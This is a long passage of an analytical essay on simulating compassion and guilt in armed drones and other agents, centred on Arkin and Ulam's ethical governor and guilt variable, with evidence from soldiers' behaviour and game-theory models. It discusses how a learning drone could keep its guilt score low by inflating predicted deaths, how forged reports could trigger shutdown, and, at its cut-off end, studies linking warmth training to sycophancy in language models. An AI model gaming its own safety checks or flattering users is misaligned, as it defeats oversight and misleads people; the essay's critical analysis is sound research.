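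Some evidence also supports her explanation. In late 2007, after the follow-up had found misconduct about as common as before, a US commander in Iraq ordered ethics training for everyone under him. Officers taught their immediate subordinates, who taught theirs, in sessions of 60 to 90 minutes built around clips from films such as *Platoon*. Warner and colleagues compared surveys from one brigade before and after the training. The share of soldiers who admitted damaging property needlessly fell from 13.6% to 5.0%, and the share who admitted hitting or kicking someone fell from 6.1% to 3.3%, though the second drop could be chance. The share who said they would report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36% to 59%.

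The researchers could not randomise the training, and they surveyed different soldiers each time. Soldiers who have just heard their own officers condemn misconduct may also admit to less of it. But the second group had seen more of several kinds of combat, which ought to have made its conduct worse. *Training for Heat-of-the-Moment Thinking* argues that military ethics training concentrates on attitudes and moral reasoning and does too little to prepare people for strong states such as anger. That may be true, but if even half of the improvement was real, Arkin gave up on training too early. The improvement also came from officers making clear what they expected, and designers can give a drone those expectations as a plain rule.

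### A resistance to killing

Human Rights Watch argued in 2018 that people treat one another humanely because they know what pain is and feel compassion for those who suffer it. It also argued that most people have an instinctive resistance to killing, which can protect lives even where the law would allow an attack. A soldier who may lawfully shoot an enemy might capture him instead. A machine has never been hurt and has nothing to lose, so it would have no such reluctance. (The organisation made this argument to interpret the phrase "principles of humanity", which appears in many treaties.)

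Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) concedes that soldiers and police officers also violate people's rights, "sometimes egregiously", but says that people uphold one another's rights every day too. That is true, but it doesn't show how often compassion is the reason. People also hold their fire because they are ordered to or because an officer is watching.

As evidence for the resistance to killing, the 2018 report quotes Dave Grossman, a retired US Army Ranger, who wrote that soldiers will often die before they can overcome it. Grossman's book *On Killing* relies heavily on the work of S. L. A. Marshall, a US Army historian who interviewed infantrymen after battles in the Second World War. Marshall claimed that only 15 to 20% of riflemen had been able or willing to fire.

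Marshall's famous number is probably worthless. In the 1980s the historian Roger Spiller looked into how Marshall had arrived at it and found no sign in Marshall's notebooks that he had compiled such statistics. An officer who had sat in on many of Marshall's interviews couldn't recall him asking who had fired.

The roboticist Noel Sharkey, in *Killing Made Easy*, accepts that the percentages may be wrong but thinks other battles support the general finding. British soldiers surrounded by Zulu warriors fired at point-blank range and hit with one round in thirteen. At Wissembourg in 1870, French troops fired 48,000 rounds at Germans crossing open ground and hit 404 of them. After Gettysburg, 90% of the 27,574 muskets collected were still loaded, and one man had loaded his 23 times without firing.

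These stories could show a reluctance to kill, but terror and bad shooting would explain them just as well. A man who rams 23 charges into a musket has more likely lost track of what he is doing than chosen each time to spare someone. Sharkey also tells of George Roupell, a British lieutenant in the First World War who walked along the trench hitting his men on the backside with his sword to stop them from firing into the air. If those men were firing high out of mercy, an officer was still able to make them stop.

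More recent research counts against a universal instinct against killing. Young (2025) describes a large study of Norwegian soldiers, including 4,053 who had served in Afghanistan, in which the effect of killing on a soldier's mental health depended more on the context than on the act. The researchers reject the idea that killing is so unnatural that it must cause moral injury. *Enjoying the violence of war (2023)* cites evidence that a substantial number of combatants come to enjoy violence, and that this can make their post-traumatic stress less severe. The soldiers who most need restraint may be the least troubled by what they do.

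A general reluctance to kill would also be an odd thing to want in a weapon, because compassion is only worth copying if it singles out the people who ought to be spared. Arkin cites Marshall's figure as a human failing, a sign that soldiers lack an "offensive spirit", whereas Human Rights Watch treats the same reluctance as a safeguard. In the situation Marshall described, a rifleman who doesn't fire at attacking troops spares people he may lawfully shoot. Some of his friends may die as a result, so no army would buy a drone that did this four times out of five.

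### Soldiers who would not shoot

The philosopher Michael Walzer provides better evidence for that kind of compassion. Arkin quotes Walzer's warning in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that fear and hysteria push soldiers towards crime. The same book also collects stories of soldiers who had an enemy in their sights and were free to shoot, but found they didn't want to.

George Orwell, fighting in Spain, saw a man run along the top of a trench half dressed, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell had come to shoot fascists, but a man holding up his trousers seemed to him a fellow creature, and he didn't fire. The Italian officer Emilio Lussu watched an Austrian officer light a cigarette and found he couldn't shoot a man in cold blood. He asked the corporal beside him to do it, and the corporal refused too. Robert Graves, sniping in France, saw a German taking a bath. He disliked the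 idea of shooting a naked man, so he passed the rifle to his sergeant, a better shot, who killed the German.

All of these enemies were lawful targets, so the restraint went beyond what the rules required. Each time it began with something ordinary, like a bath, a cigarette or a pair of trousers, that made the enemy look like a person and not much like a threat. An engineer listing such details in advance would not have thought of them all.

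The stories show that compassion can stop a soldier from shooting, but not how often it does. They come from memoirs by gifted writers, who remembered these moments because they were strange. Soldiers who did shoot in such moments didn't usually write about it. Graves's story also contains a counterexample, since the sergeant saw the same man and shot him.

### Mercy and cruelty through a drone's camera

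A drone pilot may see an enemy more closely than Orwell did. In May 2023 Ruslan Anitin, a Russian soldier, was alone in a trench near Bakhmut while Ukrainian drones dropped explosives around him. He pleaded with the pilot in gestures. The Ukrainian commander, who was watching the video, decided to try to capture him, and a drone dropped a note telling him to follow the drone if he wanted to surrender. He followed it to the Ukrainian lines. The pilot later told the *Wall Street Journal* that he had felt sorry for Anitin.

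Pity was probably not the only reason, since Ukraine wanted prisoners to question and exchange, and had already published instructions for surrendering to a drone. In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade announced that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its drones and ground robots with no Ukrainian infantry present, though people were operating those machines too. Armies choose which of these videos to release, and they have little reason to release one where the pilot ignores the man's gestures.

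Still, Anitin's case is hard to explain without a human being. He didn't use an agreed signal, so the pilot had to work out what a frightened man was trying to say, and somebody had to be willing to change the plan because of it. A current AI model might well be able to interpret him, but whether it then changed the plan would depend on what its designers had told it to do.

Seeing people clearly through the same cameras does not always stop operators from attacking them. In May 2025 a United Nations commission of inquiry concluded that Russian drone operators around Kherson had deliberately attacked civilians, and called the killings crimes against humanity. The operators could see people walking, cycling and driving, and used the video to chase them. They had cognitive empathy in the sense that they could tell who was frightened and which way those people would run.

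People have made opposite predictions about how killing from a distance affects drone crews. Arkin, drawing on Grossman, worries about "numbed killing", in which distance lets someone pretend that the dead are not people and so feel no regret. Sharkey mentions reports of a new kind of battle stress among crews who fight from a base in Nevada and then go home to dinner with their children.

Neither prediction fits the data very well. In a 2014 study of 1,084 US Air Force drone operators, Wayne Chappelle and colleagues found that 4.3% had symptoms severe enough to suggest post-traumatic stress disorder. Jean Otto and Bryant Webber reported in 2013 that drone pilots were diagnosed with mental health problems at about the same rate as pilots of crewed aircraft, after adjustment for differences such as age and past deployments. Pilots have career reasons not to report such problems, so the true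 rates may be higher.

These studies also didn't measure moral injury, which is more relevant here. Moral injury is lasting distress at having done, witnessed or failed to prevent something that violates one's own moral beliefs. Someone can have it without the nightmares and jumpiness of post-traumatic stress. The best-known evidence of it in drone crews is testimony. Brandon Bryant, a former US Air Force sensor operator, has described guiding a missile towards a building in Afghanistan and seeing what looked like a child run round the corner in the last seconds. Someone reviewing the video told the crew it was a dog. Bryant didn't believe it, and the memory stayed with him. Any guilt he felt came too late to affect the strike, and he went on working with drones for several years.

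### A mistake in the mountains

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, published by the Modern War Institute at West Point in October 2026, Ray Ramos (2026) describes a mistaken shooting he authorised while leading a Ranger platoon in the Khowst mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009. The platoon was twenty hours into a firefight, had climbed from seven thousand to ten thousand feet, and had already taken casualties. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. Ramos's snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they fired at the wrong place and hit two Rangers, one with a bullet and the other with a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

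The people Ramos endangered were fellow Rangers, and he cared about them more than he cared about almost anyone else on that mountain. He had several sources that agreed but were wrong, and he doesn't describe acting out of anger or panic. Compassion can stop a soldier from shooting someone he recognises as harmless, but it won't stop him when he has mistaken a friend for an enemy.

Ramos thinks AI that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he still wants a person to make the decision. He argues that soldiers in close combat have to infer what people intend. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hurt, hiding or planting a bomb. Ramos says a machine only compares such a scene with patterns it has learned, and that more data and computing power won't fix this. His own story is weak support for so firm a claim, since it is about experienced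 people misreading a scene despite having every advantage. It better supports the more modest claim that somebody needs to doubt the sources when they agree but are all wrong. In this case, neither Ramos's judgement nor his concern for his men led him to doubt them in time.

What he did next is easier to admire. He told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his.

### Guilt before the shot and guilt after it

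A soldier who imagines how he would feel after shooting a prisoner may decide not to shoot. This is anticipated guilt, and when it stops him, he never has to feel actual guilt. Guilt felt after the shooting can't help the prisoner. At best, it leads the soldier to admit what he did, repair what he can, and behave differently next time.

There is little evidence about what soldiers who feel guilty do the next time. Bryant felt terrible and carried on. *The impact of reported direct and indirect killing on mental health symptoms (2010)* looked at 2,797 US soldiers returning from Iraq, of whom 40% reported killing someone or being responsible for a killing. Having killed predicted post-traumatic symptoms, alcohol abuse and anger, even after controlling for combat exposure. The study measured the effects of killing, not guilt, so guilt may not be the cause. But anger was associated with mistreating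 civilians in the 2006 survey, so soldiers who feel worse after killing are not necessarily less dangerous to the people around them.

Owning up is the more valuable part, as Ramos's call to his commander shows. Many troops in the 2006 survey would not have reported a comrade for killing an innocent person, so an army can't rely on guilt to reveal such killings. A drone can do this without guilt by recording every strike and sending the record to someone outside the unit. Arkin himself suggests that robots could watch everyone on the battlefield and report violations.

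Anticipated guilt seems more worth copying than guilt felt afterward, because it can prevent the harm. The evidence for it is thin. We can't tell from Orwell's memoir whether he held his fire out of pity, because he foresaw how he would feel, or because shooting a man who was holding up his trousers seemed absurd. The difference hardly matters to a designer, because in each case the likely harm to another person counted against the shot before he decided whether to fire. Software could do the same by estimating, before every attack, who might be hurt and how likely they are to be legitimate targets, and by holding fire when the risk is too high or the estimates are too uncertain. It could also give full weight to harming strangers, which people tend to feel less guilty about.

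People usually have to feel guilt a few times before they learn to dread it. Designers can build an equivalent of that dread into a machine from the start, setting the threshold from tests and from the record of past strikes, including other drones' mistakes. Arkin and Ulam's guilt variable rises only after a strike has done unexpected harm, so it mainly copies guilt after the fact, which is less useful than dread. The advance check can also fail, as Ramos's case shows, because it depends on the weapon's estimate of whom it is about to hit. If all the sensors give the same wrong identification, the predicted harm will be low.

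A drone's restraint can also fail in the way Graves's conscience did. He avoided shooting the man in the bath, but the man died anyway because the sergeant next to Graves had no such scruple. If one drone holds fire and the network passes the target to another drone with a lower threshold for firing, the first drone's restraint does not protect the person targeted.

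## A guilt variable built for an armed drone

Ronald Arkin's laboratory at Georgia Tech built two kinds of restraint for a simulated drone. The *ethical governor* tests a proposed attack against coded rules before the weapon fires. The *ethical adaptor*, Arkin and Ulam's guilt software, reacts after an attack, disabling weapons as its guilt variable rises.

The US Army paid for the work with a three-year grant of $300,000, according to Communications of the ACM's *Ethical Robots*. Arkin spent the first year asking people what they wanted from armed robots. He reported the results in his final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009). Of the respondents, 59% thought sympathy would be beneficial in a military robot and 49% thought guilt would, while 75% were against anger. The typical respondent was an American or Western European man in his twenties or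 thirties, so the figures don't represent the public.

Arkin built a guilt variable, although more respondents had favoured sympathy. Guilt is tied to a particular act that an engineer can correct, and psychologists had already written an equation for it. He found few usable models of compassion.

### The check before the shot

Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, place the governor between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out. They took the name from James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine running within safe limits. In their tests the first piece of software proposed attacking every enemy it recognised, so all the restraint had to come from the governor. It works through these steps:

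1. It checks that the drone has identified the target with enough certainty. If not, the drone can try to get a better look.
2. It checks the prohibitions, which come from the laws of war and the orders for the mission. A single violation blocks the attack.
3. It looks for an obligation. At least one of the mission's rules must require the attack, because legal permission is not enough.
4. It searches through the available weapons, aiming patterns and release points for the combination that is most likely to destroy the target while doing the least harm to civilians.
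5. If the predicted harm is still too high for a target of that importance, the drone doesn't fire.

One test was loosely based on a real event from 2006, when the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The simulated drone recognised enemy fighters in an area where it had permission to attack. The governor's data also showed that they were in a cemetery, which counted as protected cultural property, so the governor blocked the attack and reported the rule to the human commander.

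In another test, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, an apartment block and a taxi. The governor chose a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. The mission was important enough to allow a few civilian deaths, so the drone could attack.

The fifth step needs a number that the law doesn't supply. Sharkey points out that there is no agreed measure of how many bystanders' deaths a given military advantage can justify, and that commanders decide by judgement. *"Guilty" Battlefield Robots*, a 2009 post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, agrees that people have never settled the question, but welcomes the attempt to program an answer because a programmer has to spell out steps that people usually skip over. The programmer has to enter a figure that other people can read and dispute, and can't just call a strike "proportionate",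 as a commander can, without explaining how the deaths were weighed.

### How guilt rises

After each attack, the adaptor's software estimates the damage from the drone's own sensors, reports by commanders on the ground and any other available intelligence. It compares civilian casualties, friendly casualties and damage to civilian buildings with the governor's predictions. If the harm exceeds the prediction by more than a set margin, guilt rises. The designer can set the margin for civilian casualties to zero, so that even one unexpected casualty raises guilt. Criticism from operators and other friendly personnel can also raise it.

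To decide how much it rises, Arkin and Ulam adapted a model that the psychologists Smits and De Boeck had published in 2003. It gives the probability P that a person feels guilty in a particular situation:

logit(P) = a(β − θ)

Here β is the situation's power to cause guilt, θ is the person's threshold for feeling guilty, and a is a weight for the situation. The logit of P is the natural logarithm of P/(1 − P), which turns a probability into a number with no upper or lower limit. If β equals θ, the person has a 50% chance of feeling guilty. If β is 2 higher than θ and a is 1, the chance is about 88%.

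Arkin and Ulam wanted an amount of guilt, so they dropped the probability and kept the right-hand side:

Guilt = a(β − θ)

In the drone, θ is a threshold that someone sets before the mission. The software calculates β by multiplying each of four kinds of harm by a weight and adding up the results, plus a term for the operator's input. These are the weights in the published demonstration:

| Harm | Weight |
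|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | Infinite |
| Civilian casualties | 1 |
| Civilian casualties beyond what the target's importance allows | 50 |
| Damage to civilian buildings beyond what the target's importance allows | 25 |

The factor a now depends on the mission's military necessity. It is 1 when necessity is low, 0.75 when it is medium and 0.5 when it is high, so the same harm produces half as much guilt in a high-necessity mission as in a low-necessity one. The target's importance has already affected the calculation once, by determining how much harm counts as excessive.

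The software adds each new amount to a running total, which cannot fall during the mission unless an operator intervenes. Each class of weapon has its own threshold, and the most destructive class has the lowest, so the drone loses its bombs first. Once guilt passes its maximum, the software allows no lethal action at all:

If guilt > maximum guilt, then permitted lethal actions = none

The drone can still fly and watch, but it can't fire again until people have reviewed the mission.

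### Two deaths and a damaged building

In the published example, an unmanned helicopter patrols between two areas where it may attack. It carries guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun. The maximum guilt is 100 and the mission's importance is medium.

In the first area the helicopter bombs an enemy unit, having predicted no civilian casualties and no excessive building damage. Ground forces nearby then find two dead civilians, and the helicopter's sensors detect a badly damaged building. The software calculates:

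0.75 × (0 + 2×1 + 1×50 + 1×25) = 57.75

The zero is for friendly casualties. The sum leaves out the threshold θ and the operator's input, which amounts to setting both to zero. A total of 57.75 is enough to disable the bombs, so the helicopter has to use a missile in the second area. More civilians die than predicted, guilt reaches the maximum, and the software disables every weapon.

Arkin and colleagues define the third term as the number of civilian casualties beyond those allowed, which would be two here, but they enter one because they treat the mistake as an underestimate by one level. If they had entered two, the first strike alone would have produced 95.25 points of guilt and nearly disarmed the helicopter.

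The total also depends heavily on the importance of the mission, as the same formula shows.

| Importance of mission | Guilt after the first strike | Guilt after two identical strikes | Guilt if the two deaths were foreseen and allowed, with no excessive building damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 77 | 154 | 2 |
| Medium | 57.75 | 115.5 | 1.5 |
| High | 38.5 | 77 | 1 |

On a mission of high importance, the helicopter could kill four civilians by surprise in two strikes and still be below the maximum.

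The last column of the table shows the more important case, in which the governor predicts the same two deaths and allows the strike. The terms for excessive harm are then zero, and the strike adds only 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 to the guilt variable. At that rate the helicopter could carry out 66 such strikes, killing 132 civilians, before the 67th disarmed it. Even 1.5 may be too high, because the software is supposed to start calculating guilt only when the harm exceeds the prediction. On that reading, predicted deaths, including those of the people in the taxi, would add nothing.

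So the variable mostly measures surprise, which makes the adaptor more like a fault detector than a conscience. Measuring surprise is reasonable for a weapon, since an unexpected death suggests that its sensors or predictions are unreliable, and it would be unwise to let it keep bombing. But a person would normally feel guilty about knowingly killing two taxi passengers, even for a good reason.

The weights also reproduce people's tendency to feel guiltier about harming those close to them. A single friendly casualty immediately disarms the helicopter, however important the mission, while a civilian casualty permitted by the target's importance adds at most one point of guilt. This would be a serious fault in a real weapon, but Arkin and colleagues say they chose the numbers arbitrarily and don't recommend them for any mission.

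### What the simulation tested

The adaptor ran in MissionLab, a program for planning and simulating robot missions. In test situations written by the designers, the guilt variable rose and the weapons shut down as intended. Arkin's final report to the Army describes the result as a proof of concept that demonstrates the "utility" of changing a robot's behaviour according to its emotional state.

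The published example doesn't show that the formula is better than a simpler rule. Suppose a rule had taken away the helicopter's bombs after the first strike that killed more civilians than predicted, and all its weapons after the second. The helicopter would have behaved the same way, without an equation or any mention of guilt. The formula can make finer distinctions, but they are only as good as its weights, which the designers made up.

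The example also shows the helicopter killing more civilians after its guilt has risen. Its first mistake was a bad prediction. The adaptor responded by taking away the bombs but didn't change how the governor made predictions, and the next one was wrong too. A smaller weapon will usually kill fewer people when the software is wrong, but requiring more certainty about who is nearby would have dealt with the cause.

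Arkin and colleagues did plan for the drone to learn from its mistakes. A review after the mission could add new prohibitions for later missions. This step most resembles guilt, but they hadn't implemented it. The part they built only makes the drone withdraw from fighting, which is closer to shame.

They suggest that simulation or trial-and-error learning could eventually set the adaptor's numbers. Learning would add a danger if it could also adjust the governor's predictions. Because predicted deaths add little to the guilt variable, the software might learn to keep its guilt low by predicting more deaths instead of causing fewer. The governor would limit this on minor missions by blocking attacks with high predicted harm, but it allows more harm when the target is important.

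### The operator's override

An operator can lift the adaptor's ban on firing by explicitly taking responsibility and accepting an outside review. In the helicopter demonstration, the operator starts to do so.

*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) sets out how such overrides should work. Two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior, must separately authorise the drone to fire when the governor has forbidden it. The screen lists every rule the attack would break, and the operator has to tick each one. The software then reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. One person can stop an attack without giving an explanation.

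A second authorisation protects against one rash operator, but not against two people who agree to do something terrible. Given how many troops in the 2006 survey would not have reported a comrade, a signature from the same unit is a weak safeguard. The message to outsiders is a better safeguard, though it arrives after the decision. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan don't generally recommend these overrides, and say it may be wise to leave them out so that the system can err only on the side of not firing.

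Their logic for combining the two decisions is also flawed. It uses an exclusive-or, which reverses the governor's decision whenever the override is on. Suppose the governor approves an attack and the operator stops it with the override. If an ambulance then arrives and the governor withdraws approval, the same override reverses that decision too, and the drone may fire. The two-person requirement would prevent this only if the software treated "stop" and "fire anyway" as separate commands.

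The same paper replies to Sparrow's argument that nobody can fairly be held responsible for an autonomous weapon's crimes. Before a mission, the operator logs in, accepts each rule that requires the drone to attack, reads any prohibitions that have changed since their training, and types their name to take responsibility. The software isn't allowed to learn new rules during the mission, so the operator knows which ones they have accepted. In the published test, an experimenter played an inexperienced user and the system displayed the right rules. The procedure identifies who accepted responsibility, which is useful to a court. But blaming that person for a death they couldn't have predicted would still be unfair, and the adaptor's guilt variable rises mainly when nobody predicted the harm.

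### Does guilt come too late?

LaGrandeur (2015), in *Could Artificial Morals and Emotions Make Robots Safer?*, objects that guilt software can only start working after the weapon has done something terrible. This is true of the adaptor, but Arkin answers that the governor is there to prevent the first harm. The adaptor is a backup for when the governor fails, and should be judged by whether it reduces further harm.

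LaGrandeur also doubts that a robot could learn much from one mistake, since battlefield situations are rarely identical. He asks how many atrocities it would have to commit before it had enough examples to avoid committing more. This is a strong objection to the review stage that Arkin and colleagues didn't build. It doesn't affect the shutdown, because disabling a drone's bombs prevents it from using them in any situation.

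His complaint that guilt is not simply true or false doesn't apply to the adaptor either, because the adaptor has a graded total and several thresholds. He was discussing an earlier report by Arkin. Unlike human guilt, which eases with time and amends, the drone's guilt can only rise until the mission ends. This is safer for a weapon, because the drone can't regain the use of its bombs just by going an hour without an accident.

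### Words that promise too much

Sharkey thinks the safety constraints are the useful part of Arkin's work and might reduce civilian deaths. He objects to describing them in the language of emotion, which he says confuses the safety issues and creates "false expectations".

Arkin and colleagues state in a footnote that "guilt" refers to a variable and that the robot feels nothing, but that caveat can get lost when others describe the software. The *New York Times Magazine* featured it in December 2009 as "Guilty Robots", and The Volokh Conspiracy's post about the item described a robot becoming more "worried" as the estimated damage rose. An update to the post suggested that "regret" would be a better word. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems*, which favours these weapons, mistakenly uses the guilt software's name, the "Ethical Adaptor", for the component that blocks unlawful attacks.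 A weapons buyer who made the same mistake could think that guilt prevents the first unlawful attack.

Sharkey also worries that armies could use a "robot soldier with a conscience" to calm political opposition, or to shift blame for civilian deaths from commanders to machines. Arkin's own survey suggests people are already willing to blame machines. Respondents blamed robots less than any other party, but 40% still held an autonomous robot responsible for its lethal errors to a significant or very significant extent. The survey didn't test whether calling a robot guilty would raise that figure.

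One argument for using the word "guilt" instead of a plainer label such as "excess harm" is that the psychology of guilt helped Arkin and Ulam design a running total and a threshold for acting on it. That is a good reason to cite the psychologists, but not to put the word on an operator's screen.

### Harm the drone doesn't see

The adaptor can react only to harm that someone detects. In the helicopter example, ground forces found the bodies. If there had been no soldiers nearby, the helicopter would have registered only the damaged building:

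0.75 × (1×25) = 18.75

That is less than a third of the published total for the same deaths. Armies often use drones where they have no troops on the ground, and bodies under a collapsed roof don't show up on camera. A drone with poor sensors would therefore accumulate less guilt than one with good sensors and keep its weapons longer.

Arkin and colleagues reply that they designed the adaptor to make the drone less destructive when results are uncertain or inaccurate. This works if the drone detects its error. If it doesn't, the absence of recorded deaths looks like a successful prediction. If nobody could check the results of an attack, a more cautious design would disable the bombs until somebody had.

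Identifying people is just as important. Sharkey imagines a little girl who points her ice cream at a robot and dies because it mistakes the ice cream for a weapon. If the software then records her as a fighter, the guilt variable doesn't rise, because the adaptor has no category for dead enemies. Sharkey was writing about older sensors, which he thought could detect a human being but not much else. Today's AI recognises objects far better, but it would still have to recognise its own mistake from wreckage. Briggs, in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, examines how ethical reasoning in robots depends on low-level perception. Arkin's governor relies on that perception before the shot and the adaptor relies on it afterwards, so one error can make both fail.

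### Making a drone disarm itself

Sharkey asks what would happen if an enemy tricked a robot into killing civilians, for instance by putting weapons on the roof of a school or hospital. A drone with a guilt variable would lose its most destructive weapons if it caused deaths it hadn't predicted, and another such strike could disarm it completely. This would give the enemy a new reason to hide civilians near likely targets.

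False reports might raise the guilt variable without anyone being killed, because the adaptor accepts information from commanders and other intelligence sources. A forged report of one friendly casualty would be especially effective, since such a casualty has infinite weight. The designers could require confirmation before a report changed the variable, but this would also delay the response to a true report.

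The override is meant to let people correct a false shutdown, but it also lets them dismiss a justified one. An operator who has heard that enemies fake civilian deaths may assume that the latest report is fake. Any rule that stops a weapon after civilian deaths creates this problem, whether or not the rule involves guilt. Armies already accept a similar problem when they hold fire near hospitals, even though some enemies take advantage of that.

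### Compassion written into law

The adaptor imitates guilt but has no model of compassion. Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that some people may see this as a serious fault in a battlefield robot. They reply that the laws of war already require much of what compassion would, including protection for civilians, the wounded and civilian property. In their view, a robot that strictly follows these laws exhibits compassion. For example, if the governor finds that a target has surrendered or is too badly hurt to fight, it blocks the attack and asks friendly forces to take the target prisoner.

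This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a machine must feel pity to spare a wounded man. It is a weaker answer in the case of Orwell's half-dressed soldier and the other lawful targets in Walzer's stories, because a robot that only followed the law could have shot them all.

The governor is a little more restrained than the law, because it allows an attack only if a mission rule also requires it. A merciful commander could write rules narrow enough to exclude such men. But if the orders said to attack enemy soldiers in the area, the governor would allow an attack on a man holding up his trousers. Any mercy beyond the law would have to come from the people who wrote the rules, before they knew who would be in the trench.

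### After the Army project

Arkin handed in the project in 2009 and told Communications of the ACM that researchers typically get "little or no feedback" on such work. He didn't know whether the Pentagon would ever use it. In his case for ethical autonomy, he called the architecture "very preliminary" and said the problems still to solve included telling combatants from civilians and adapting the rules after a violation. There is no public sign that any army has since fitted the adaptor to a weapon.

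Researchers applied the ideas to civilian robots instead. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) describes a 2017 project in which Shim and Arkin adapted the governor for robots that assist the carers of people with Parkinson's disease. Arkin also hoped to extend the work on guilt to compassion, empathy and remorse in robots that look after children or older people, though he warned that artificial emotions could encourage unhealthy attachments to machines.

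In a project for the US National Science Foundation, Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner (2019) adapted the guilt formula to calculate empathy. *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI* (human-robot interaction) proposes the formula a(β − θ), where β is the same kind of weighted sum. The factor a now reflects how much the situation calls for empathy, whereas in the drone it reduced guilt when the mission was important. The result helps the robot choose when ethical theories recommend different actions, rather than switching anything off. For example, it could help the robot decide whether to lose a game on purpose to cheer up a child.

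The other test case was a robot that helps an older adult sort pills, where a comforting lie might reduce frustration but a mistake could be dangerous. In *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Chen, Surendran and colleagues (2022) surveyed ordinary adults and ethics experts about both cases. The public was wary of deceiving a person who was doing badly at the pill task, and most of the ethical theories the experts applied also supported caution. Chen, Arkin and colleagues then designed a pill-sorting robot that consults a library of such judgements before it acts.

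## Simulated guilt and empathy in game-playing agents and language models

Researchers have also given something like guilt or empathy to unarmed agents. Some are small programs that play a simple game against one another. Others are language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn to predict the next words in large amounts of text. Both kinds are far easier to test than drones but are not much like them.

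### A game that rewards cheating

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. Suppose a player who cooperates loses 1 point and the other player gains 2. Each then gains 1 point if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gains 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. Defecting earns a player 1 point more whatever the other does, so two selfish players end up with nothing. In the repeated version, the same two players meet for many rounds, and cooperating can leave a player better off because each can react to what the other did before.

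Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2023), in *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt*, filled a simulated population with players of this game and let the successful strategies spread. After playing, agent A compares its score with that of another agent, B, and copies B's strategy with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A)))

Here f_A and f_B are the two scores, and β sets how much the difference matters. With β at 1, as in the study, an agent has about an 88% chance of copying another that scored 2 points more, and a 50% chance of copying one with the same score. Occasionally an agent switches to a random strategy, which lets new strategies enter the population.

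### Guilt that costs points

The study extends a 2017 model by Pereira and others in which guilt is a counter. The counter starts at zero and rises by 1 whenever the agent does something it classes as wrong. Once the count reaches the agent's threshold, G, the agent can lower it by giving up γ points per unit, and may also switch from defecting to cooperating. Arkin and Ulam's ethical adaptor also has a running total and thresholds, but it takes away weapons instead of points.

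Cimpeanu and colleagues used only the two extreme thresholds. Agents with G = 0 take a payoff penalty after every defection that counts as wrong, and agents with an infinite G never do. The researchers also distinguished two kinds of guilt. An agent with *non-social guilt* takes the penalty for its own defection regardless of how its partner behaves. An agent with *social guilt* takes it only if its partner also shows guilt after doing wrong, and finding out reduces its payoff by an extra γₛ.

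The population began with six strategies. Two had no guilt, and one of these always cooperated while the other always defected. The remaining four defected in the first round, and each combined one of the two kinds of guilt with either reforming afterwards or continuing to defect.

The table shows ten rounds in which guilt deducts 1 point and checking on a partner deducts 0.1. The guilt-prone agents in the table are the ones that reform.

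| Strategy | Score against its own kind | Score against a guiltless defector | What that defector scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiltless defector | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Non-social guilt | 8 | −10 | 18 |
| Social guilt | 7.9 | −1 | 0 |

Two agents with non-social guilt both defect once, lose 1 point each, and then cooperate for nine rounds, so each earns 9 − 1 = 8 points. But if one of them meets a defector without guilt, only the agent with guilt switches to cooperating. It loses a point in each of the nine remaining rounds, while the defector gains 18 points in total. An agent with social guilt detects no guilt in the defector and keeps defecting, so it loses only the points deducted for checking.

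In a population where everyone plays everyone, non-social guilt therefore died out. Social guilt could spread among guiltless defectors if

γ + (Ω + 1)γₛ < (Ω − 1)(b − c)

where Ω is the number of rounds, b is what cooperation gives the partner, and c is what it costs. In the example the left side is 2.1 and the right side is 9, so the condition holds easily. If checking cost more than about 0.73 points a round, it would fail.

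Guilt also has to carry a large enough penalty. If the penalty is only half a point, an agent that incurs it every round but keeps defecting against a reformed partner ends up with 12 points, more than the 8.4 that two reformed agents each get. If the penalty is 2 points, the unreformed agent ends up with −3. If the penalty is very large, cooperators who never incur it replace the guilt-prone agents, and defectors then exploit the cooperators. Cooperation peaked when guilt took away about as many points as cooperating did.

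Even social guilt isn't stable when everyone plays everyone. Once most agents have it, an agent can save points by not checking its partners. The population drifts towards non-social guilt, defectors invade, and the cycle starts again.

Guilt did much better when agents played only their neighbours. On a grid of 900 agents with four neighbours each, social guilt dominated over a wide range of penalties, from about 1 to 8 points, as long as checking took few points. In networks of 1,000 agents where a few had very many connections, even non-social guilt became common when cooperation was valuable enough. Guilt-prone agents formed clusters and mostly met partners who reformed too.

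The most useful lesson for an engineer is probably that a penalty smaller than the agent's gain from doing harm won't stop the harm. The ethical adaptor has a weakness here because its formula halves guilt on missions of high military necessity, when a commander has the most to gain from a risky strike.

Every defection in the model is deliberate. *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (2019) instead considers a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which players sometimes make mistakes, which is closer to the case of a drone that misidentifies a target. Cimpeanu and colleagues cite a 2003 experiment in which making uncooperative human players feel guilty led them to cooperate more. But those players could already feel guilt, so the experimenters only had to prompt it.

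### What warmth does to a language model's answers

Developers often train language models to sound caring. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested what else this changes. (They first released the study in 2025, as *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*.)

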